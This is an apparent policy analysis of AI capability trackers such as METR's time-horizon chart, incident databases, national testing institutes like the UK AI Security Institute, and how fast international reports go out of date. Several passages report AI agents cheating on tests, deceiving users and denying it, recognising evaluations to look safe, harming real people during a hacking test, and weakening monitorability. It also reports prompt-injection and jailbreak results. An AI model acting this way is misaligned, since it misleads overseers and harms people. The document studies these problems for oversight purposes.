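These intervals are very wide. In January 2026, METR warned readers to take the error bars seriously, and one of its researchers wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Still, the jump that impressed Cotra in March was less certain than the two headline figures made it look.

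The human times add to the uncertainty. Few people will spend several days on a test task, so METR often has to estimate how long the longest tasks would take. For the task set it introduced in January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of 31 long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

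That makes the trend more trustworthy than any one model's horizon, but equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

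METR's tracker is also slower than the word "live" suggests. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the work takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. METR also skips some models. In May 2026 its page had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### Recording incidents

Benchmarks measure what a model can do under conditions the tester chose, while incident databases record what has gone wrong in ordinary use. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to search news articles from around the world for harm involving AI, group articles about the same event and sort the events by type. The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it qualifies and link it to other reports of the same event. Either database can list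 an event soon after the first news story, but both depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to AI.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a narrower list of cases in which AI agents went beyond their instructions or deceived people. It includes 25 incidents with elements of both. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent disabled the systems that monitored it or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

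Details like these may help a regulator more than the total number of incidents, because they point to a remedy. A regulator could ask companies whether a person or software reviews their agents' logs. The news can miss many such incidents, since 18 of those on the list came from METR's own tests of models that developers had shared with it. But METR left out some of the cheating it found in those tests, so the list can't be used to work out how often agents misbehave.

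### Tracking how models behave

A capability score doesn't show whether a model follows its instructions, so some trackers measure behaviour separately. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The company puts AI agents through 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A bank that wants an agent to handle its accounts should care about that difference. The tracker is too new for anyone to know how quickly Gray Swan will add future models.

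To calculate a cheating rate, testers need a rule for what counts as cheating and a way to read thousands of long records. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a run as cheating when a model goes outside the test's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. A second language model reads the full record of the tested model's reasoning and actions and labels any cheating. Staff refined this second model to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples they had found themselves. It can still miss cases, so the institute treats its rates as minimums. Testers with different rules could report very different rates for the same model.

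Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, runs a platform that monitors Chinese and Western models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each risk, Concordia scores how capable a model is and how safely it behaves, then combines the two scores into a risk index. Concordia reports quarterly, so its findings can be up to three months old.

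The platform could reduce distrust between rival governments, because officials on both sides can compare its results with those of Western testers. If the results matched, negotiators would have some shared facts without having to approve a joint text.

### When tests stop working

Questions and answers from public benchmarks often end up on the internet, where developers collect training data, so a model may have seen the answers before the test. An agent with internet access can also look them up during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" and found examples in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software bugs. A high score may then reflect memorized or looked-up answers more than programming skill. Human reviewers confirmed the cases of cheating that NIST's software detected, but the software may have missed others.

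Tests also become too easy. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because too few of its tasks were hard enough to show where the best models fail. It did not publish results from the longer set of tasks until more than six months later. For much of 2026, the best-known tracker of AI capabilities couldn't measure the most capable models precisely.

The shape of the curve can also distort horizon estimates when there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original 2025 results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours. It failed every two-to-four-hour task, which pulled the whole curve down. The critique objects to drawing conclusions about national competition or the arrival of human-level AI from just 14 samples.

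Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a different problem because it can make a dangerous model look safe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. A cheating rate of 0.8% could therefore mean that a model rarely cheats, or that it recognises scenarios designed to tempt it and avoids cheating in them. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the scenarios, but the percentage alone can't rule it out.

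Incident counts depend on press coverage. When a chatbot is in the news, journalists look for similar stories and people submit more reports. A fraud in a country with few reporters, or in a language that a database covers badly, may never appear. The UN Panel reports that more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Because use is growing, incidents could rise even if each conversation became safer. A regulator could easily be wrong to conclude that the danger has doubled because the number of incidents has.

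### What stays out of public view

METR publishes a horizon only after a model is public. A government may need the information earlier, while a company is deciding whether to release a model or is already using it internally.

Some outside testers get access before release, but how much they can establish varies. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR couldn't determine an upper limit on its abilities from the tests. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

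To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary before METR signed off on it. The public had the summary by the time the model was released, but a cautious reader would not treat it as fully independent.

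The most revealing evidence may never become public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers.

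Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But withholding those details leaves a minister with a conclusion and little means of checking it. A public tracker can't fix this, since its operators can't publish what companies won't let them share.

### Two readings of a one-week horizon

Even an accurate figure may not settle how worried a government should be. For example, people use METR's time horizon of about a working week to argue for opposite conclusions.

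If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year. By the end of 2027, AI systems would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about ten working weeks. Someone worried about rapid progress might conclude that AI could soon do much of the work of building better AI, and that governments have very little time to prepare.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

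The difference in reliability explains part of the contrast between a working week and a few minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon was already less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. But Naam uses 80% figures on both sides of the comparison, so reliability can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps. The type of work probably explains much of the rest. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while an employee's request may depend on earlier conversations or on what a colleague is likely to want. Naam's comparison also has weaknesses, because the longer figures are extrapolations from Epoch's index, not METR measurements, and employees choose which tasks they give to an AI.

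Other evidence supports the distinction between tasks that are easy to check and those that need judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. When Epoch looked for signs that progress had sped up, it found them mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

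The reading a government should use therefore depends on the risk. Breaking into a computer system has a clear test of success, and an attacker can often try again, so METR's 50% horizon may be a reasonable warning sign for cybersecurity. Naam's minutes are probably the better guide for a ministry that wants to replace caseworkers with AI. Whether AI can take over AI research is harder to judge, because the work includes both programming, which models do well, and choosing what to study, which they still do badly. A tracker can combine these into one number only if someone decides how much each part matters.

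### How supporters answer these problems

Supporters of monitoring can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that governments should fix the trackers. Testers can reduce leaks by keeping their tasks private. METR, for example, runs its private tasks only through providers that agree not to retain the data, which makes the tasks less likely to end up in a developer's training set. Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, but a tester could reduce this problem by letting a few independent reviewers see them.

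Testers can also write harder tasks, as METR did in November, but the cost rises quickly. Timing several experts on a month-long project would take months of paid work, and the task might become too easy for the models soon afterwards. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2026 Safety Report, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests but said much more work was needed, Newsroom America reports.

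Mandatory reporting is the usual remedy for gaps in incident databases. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A legal duty makes databases less dependent on journalists and can cover events inside companies. The reports help a public tracker only if the authority publishes them, or at least totals and summaries. Companies may disagree with regulators about what counts as serious, so the law needs a clear definition.

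Monitoring models in ordinary use may help with evaluation awareness, because there is no test for the model to recognise. Secret tasks and legal duties don't solve that problem. The UN Panel lists such measurement among its remedies for the evidence dilemma, and warns that using AI systems without systematic monitoring risks harm that is hard to detect. Monitoring needs access to records of real conversations and actions, which raises privacy problems and again depends on the companies. It also comes too late to prevent the first serious failure.

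### Reports and trackers use the same evidence

The UN Panel doesn't treat its annual report as a substitute for trackers. It says any snapshot of the field needs "a commitment to revision", and its report uses the kind of measurement that trackers produce. In July the Panel wrote that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November, METR's latest estimate was 3.6 months, just below that range.

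The Panel's report provides context that a chart can't, by presenting the doubling time alongside the problems AI systems still have with reliability, multi-step projects and many of the world's languages. An official in a country without its own testers could quickly get the newest figure from METR's website, but would find it harder to decide whether to believe Cotra or Naam about what it means.

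Live monitoring and periodic assessment are partly stages of one process. Testers collect results, and a panel later compares them with other evidence and explains where experts disagree. If METR and Epoch stopped testing new models, the panel's next annual report would have to rely more on what companies chose to publish.

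## The case for national assessments

A government with its own testers doesn't have to wait for a company or a nonprofit to publish results. Suppose a health minister wants to know whether a model due out next week could help criminals shut down hospital computers. Neither international report will address this in time, and METR didn't design its tracker to answer it. A national institute can ask the developer for early access, run the model against a copy of a hospital network, and compare the results with what the intelligence services know about the gangs that attack hospitals. It can then brief the minister privately while there is still time to warn hospitals or ask the developer for stronger safeguards.

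Supporters of national assessments think these are worth more to someone facing a decision than a broad review or an internationally agreed text. The Safety Report and the UN Panel rely mostly on published evidence, and neither answers to anyone who can order action.

The UK is the best-documented example. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for a minister. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in its first three years the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

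### From early access to official advice

In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company with weak defences. Its staff then built harder cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Designers had planted a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find, but they did not plant one in Zero Energy. Its defences follow many of the practices that experts recommend for real networks.

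The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the range's design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its staff see secret reporting on real attacks, so they could judge whether the range looked like a network worth attacking. Few outside testers could get that kind of help.

OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testers ran from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI launched the model within about a week. The institute published the results on 1 December:

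| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before. Its head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability on its own risk scale, and the institute said its results supported that rating. Ministers therefore had a check on OpenAI's claim from outside the company.

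The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told British organisations that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC thinks a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. None of the NCSC's advice was new, but it wanted organisations to act on that advice faster.

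The public record therefore shows official advice following model access by about three weeks. The government hasn't published what its officials told ministers in the 18 days between the last test and the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether the results changed any minister's mind. But they can see that a government agency in direct contact with British companies was ready to respond. By comparison, the evidence in the latest Safety Report ends at least four months before the institute announced that a model had completed even "The Last Ones".

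The test was run with the safeguards off, so it measured what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its protections. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the result doesn't reflect performance in public use. That is only partly reassuring, because the institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

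### A forecast in words of probability

National bodies also make forecasts. In May 2025 the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which uses the British intelligence community's fixed vocabulary for probability. In that vocabulary, "almost certain" means a chance of at least 95%, and "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, and so make attacks more frequent and intense. It thought advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027.

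This wording helps a minister more than a statement that AI "may" increase cybercrime. A risk of 25% to 35% is high enough to justify spending on defences, even though the forecast term for it is "unlikely". Fixed terms also let others check the NCSC's record over many forecasts.

The Zero Energy runs don't prove this forecast wrong. A model that breaks into a simulated network with its safeguards off hasn't carried out a real attack, and an event with a 30% chance will sometimes happen. But if the NCSC made the forecast again in December 2026, it would probably choose a different word for the likelihood.

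### What two years of British testing found

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed in December 2025. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as a summary designed to cut through hype and misinformation.

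The institute's assessment draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The simplest tests are sets of questions and hacking puzzles that a computer can grade. In longer tasks, models write instructions for a laboratory experiment, and agents work through a simulated environment on their own. Specialists also try to get past the models' safeguards, and some studies measure how much an AI system helps people who use it. The institute usually ran each task ten times per model.

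| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on tests of skills a model would need to copy itself | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |

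The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or possibly faster, since the institute treats that figure as an upper bound. Task length here means experts' estimates of how long a person would need. The rising score for self-copying measures models' ability to copy themselves, and the institute had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously.

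Some of the most useful results for a minister concern biology. On more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on average. The best models exceeded that baseline by up to 60%, which implies a score of about 61%. Such scores don't show whether a model would help someone in practice, so the institute also asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing feasible instructions than those who had only the internet.

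If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, which is less than the 94% a reader might assume but still a large effect. The 95% range for the institute's figures is roughly 3 to 8 times. Writing good instructions also isn't the same as carrying them out in a laboratory, though the institute did check some AI-written instructions in one.

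Safeguards also improved. For at least some types of harmful request, specialists needed 40 times as much effort to bypass one model's protections as to bypass those of a model released six months earlier.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is less useful to someone choosing between products. The institute designed it to show trends rather than compare named models or developers, and it withholds details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. A hospital can learn that safeguards vary greatly, but not which supplier's are weak. An international panel that cites the results has to trust the institute's account of tests the panel can't inspect.

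### A warning about oversight

On 2 December 2026, a day after the Zero Energy results, the institute published a warning about tools for controlling AI agents. Developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, so many use a second language model as a monitor. It reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. This works only if what the monitor reads contains signs of a problem that it can detect.

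In May the institute predicted that the properties this kind of oversight depends on would weaken unless somebody intervened. It then tracked those properties in each frontier model it tested before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

METR concluded from its list of incidents that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The trend Taylor and colleagues describe suggests that a regulator shouldn't assume such monitoring will be enough for next year's agents. Early access let the institute compare successive models on the same properties and publish within seven months of its prediction, before either international body could have covered the trend in a regular edition.

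### Access that others can withdraw

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on voluntary arrangements, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Those arrangements partly failed in September 2026.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and had also made the request "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a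 month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model.

The White House soon changed its mind. By 11 October, developers could again give Britain early access to their models without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. A month later, the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

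Seventeen days is a short time, but three new models came out in the week the request became public. It is understandable that the United States wants to patch its own systems first, and any government with leading AI companies might want the same. But British ministers' best source of information now depends on the goodwill of a company and a foreign government. If the two countries disagreed over AI policy, the United States could cut off the evidence just when British ministers needed it.

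A British law could compel companies to provide access. It would help most with a reluctant company and much less if the US government objected, because an American developer facing conflicting demands would probably obey its own government. In June the US government showed that it would use export controls to restrict a model. The AI Security Institute isn't asking for such powers anyway. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers and wants to develop good practice with them. Working with developers keeps relations friendly, and testers probably get more help from a willing company than from one under a court order. But it also gives the institute a reason to avoid offending the companies it tests.

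Testers can also lose time through their own mistakes. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. So for part of September, British ministers had neither normal access to new American models nor a full set of tests to run on them.

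Even a completed test can give misleading results. In July the institute reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Governments with a stake in the answer

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does work similar to the British institute's. It is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) shows how one document can combine evaluating AI with promoting American industry.

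CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on performance, cost, security and political censorship. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other federal agencies. In one security test, testers planted hidden instructions to divert AI agents from their users' tasks. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents that used leading American models. When testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

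Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof of American superiority and a warning against relying on foreign AI. His framing doesn't make the numbers wrong, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the public tests. An agent that obeys a hacker's hidden instructions is also a danger to whoever uses it, whatever their country. National interest is more likely to affect the choice of questions than the accuracy of the results. CAISI measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but a reader in Brazil or Kenya might also want to know which American assumptions appear in the American models' answers.

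Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested older models, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest different policies. Someone who reads only the American evaluation might decide to keep Chinese models out of government offices. The British result is a reason to prepare for dangerous skills to spread regardless of which models those offices buy.

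Together with the Zero Energy result, it also gives a rough deadline. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, a model that anyone could download might match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills between about March and June 2027. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model, so the November tests without safeguards would then fairly reflect what criminals had. The gap may not hold, but a minister could plan around the forecast.

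Britain has commercial interests of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British companies that test AI systems, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They argue reasonably that standards and shared tools would lower the cost of testing for everyone. But if the institute had to build up a testing industry, it would have a reason to conclude that AI needs a lot of testing.

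China's published documents are harder to compare with either. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, categorizes AI risks and sets out measures against them. The risks include loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, both of which also worry Western testers. The framework is useful evidence of what Chinese officials consider dangerous, but it gives no test results for named models, so a minister in another country can't use it to judge whether DeepSeek's latest model is safe to install.

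### Countries that cannot test for themselves

Most governments couldn't repeat any of this work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. It also reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Ten countries besides the UK have set up bodies like the British institute, which leaves more than 170 UN members without one.

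Sharing tools reduces the cost of national assessments. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and several other national institutes use it, including the American one. A small team in another country can start from working software, although it still needs skilled staff and access to the models.

National institutes have also tested models together through an international network founded in 2024. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, members tested the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. No single institute could easily have found enough native speakers to judge the answers, and the results matter to countries whose languages developers neglect. But both models were already available to download, so the exercise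 didn't require a company to share an unreleased model with ten governments, which would be much harder to ask for.

A government with no testers can still read what others publish. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain is well placed to act as an honest broker because it is neither of the two AI superpowers. Their argument has some merit, since British testers have reported bad news about American models and taken Chinese ones seriously. The September episode weakens it, because China doesn't see a broker as fully neutral if it needs American permission to see American models.

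Each government also decides for itself what to publish. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to release it. An official in another country may learn that a model passed an American review but be unable to find out what the review required.

### Testers inside the company

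Some of the same information can reach the public without government involvement. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Five days later METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It gave less weight to their training or to Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods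 would detect a higher risk.

It matters to a minister whether a country is safe because of good safeguards or because AI models are still limited. Good safeguards may keep the country safe when the next model arrives, but a country that relies on models being limited has to reassess the risk each time. A national institute might have given its minister the same finding in private, but METR published it for everyone, including governments that have no institute.

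METR can't do everything a state can. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, and METR has no secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. But foreign ministries have no obvious reason to think METR is promoting a national industry, except that it is American.

METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An international panel that reviewed only the public version, however carefully, would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

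## How fast do a report's findings go out of date?

Even a panel that saw everything METR saw at Anthropic would have to stop collecting evidence before publishing, and its findings would start to go out of date from then on. The faster the subject changes, the more this matters. For the length of task that AI systems can complete, simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the resulting error.

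### The age of the evidence

Suppose a report is published *L* months after its evidence cut-off, and the next edition comes out *T* months later. The report's newest evidence is *L* months old at publication and *L* + *T* months old when the next edition replaces it. If a policymaker reads the report on a random day between editions, its newest evidence will be *L* + *T*/2 months old on average.

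Now suppose that a capability doubles every *D* months, and that the report describes it correctly as of the cut-off. Once the evidence is *a* months old, the report understates the capability by a factor of

$$F = 2^{a/D}$$

For the 2026 Safety Report, *L* is about 2 months, and *T* will be about 12 if the next edition comes out in February 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts *D* at 4 to 7 months for certain software tasks.

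| When the minister reads the report | Age of the evidence | Factor if *D* is 7 months | Factor if *D* is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| On publication | 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Halfway to the next edition | 8 months | 2.2 | 4 |
| Just before the next edition | 14 months | 4 | 11 |

The error grows fastest towards the end of the interval, so its average over the year, 2.3 to 4.8, is slightly higher than the halfway figures.

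In December 2026, the Safety Report's newest evidence is about a year old, which gives a factor of 3.3 to 8. The newest sources in the UN Panel's July report date from about the start of June, so its factor is 1.8 to 2.8. Most of that advantage comes from the Panel's later publication date, because its shorter delay between evidence and publication accounts for only about one month of the difference in age.

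### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that the writers updated every finding on the last possible day, which they can't do for a report of this length. Bengio and colleagues write that the most capable systems succeed half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks. These figures match the results METR posted for GPT-5 on 6 August 2025. METR posted a result for a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, before the report's cut-off, and on 19 December it posted a 50% figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

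When the edition came out on 3 February 2026, its two-hour figure was already too low by a factor of 2.1. The formula gives a factor of at most 1.4 counting from the cut-off, but 1.8 to 2.8 counting from August, when METR published the measurement. Readers can tell how old a finding is from the date of the study behind it.

*D* isn't constant, either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's tracker, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Early in 2026, a LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending much of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling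 time still implies tenfold growth a year, so growth hadn't slowed by then.

Progress could speed up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If progress on a capability runs twice as fast, its doubling time *D* halves and the error factor is squared, so a finding that would have been off by a factor of 4 is off by a factor of 16. A panel that assumes last year's doubling time will therefore make its largest errors when progress accelerates.

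Several findings support the general shape of the curve. METR compared several curves with its data up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line. The trends at 50% and 80% reliability are very similar, and METR found similar exponential growth outside software, though from different starting levels. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to most changes in method, but notes that it could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, which outsiders don't have the data to check.

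The meaning of this factor is less certain. The main coding improvement in the 2026 edition, from tasks of under 10 minutes to tasks of about half an hour, falls mostly in the range where Fithian found little difference in difficulty for AI. That improvement may have required only a modest gain in ability, while the later move from half an hour to many hours probably required much more. A factor of 11 also doesn't make AI 11 times as dangerous, because an AI that can work for longer still has to find a weakness to exploit.

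The formula also can't be applied to ordinary work without evidence that it holds outside tests. According to Naam, the length of task that AI could complete for OpenAI's staff grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had suggested. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, easily checked tasks.

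The formula does reasonably well on METR's measure. The best time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025 to about a working week in November 2026, roughly an eightfold increase in eleven months if a working week is 40 hours. The UN Panel's range of doubling times implies an increase of 3 to 6.7 times. Those doubling times were a little too long, although the uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take people is large enough to account for the difference.

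### OpenAI's o3 and the chair's note

Progress also comes in jumps with particular models, which a smooth curve doesn't show. Work on the first Safety Report finished on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which no earlier model had reached 2%. With a large amount of computing power, o3 also scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning that many experts had expected AI to take longer to do well on.

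The report was due out on 29 January 2025, which left too little time to rewrite it. Bengio added a chair's note at the front, where he described the o3 results and wrote that they suggested progress might stay fast or accelerate. He asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished their risk assessments, and cautioned that there was no public evidence yet of what o3 could do outside tests.

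The delay was under two months, for which the formula predicts an error of at most 1.4, but the score on FrontierMath rose more than twelvefold. A minister who relied on the formula alone would have thought the first edition was nearly current when it came out.

The note was a sensible but limited fix. It could report OpenAI's scores within weeks, but it couldn't update the chapters on cyberattacks or biological weapons because the necessary evidence didn't exist. METR posted its first time horizon for o3 on 16 April, 11 weeks after the report appeared. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts that time horizon at around 110 minutes.

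### Three benchmarks across the editions

Scores on three well-known benchmarks show how quickly a report's figures go out of date. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. FrontierMath problems take experts hours or days. Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from more than 100 fields and came out in January 2025, after the first edition's cut-off.

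The first Key Update compared AI models' test scores at the start of 2025 with those in October. Google published newer results for two of the tests in November, when it launched Gemini 3 Pro.

| Benchmark | OpenAI's result for o3, December 2024 | Key Update: around the start of 2025 | Key Update: October 2025 | A later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | About 5% | About 25% | 37.5% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
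| GPQA Diamond | 88% | About 75% | 85% | 92% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
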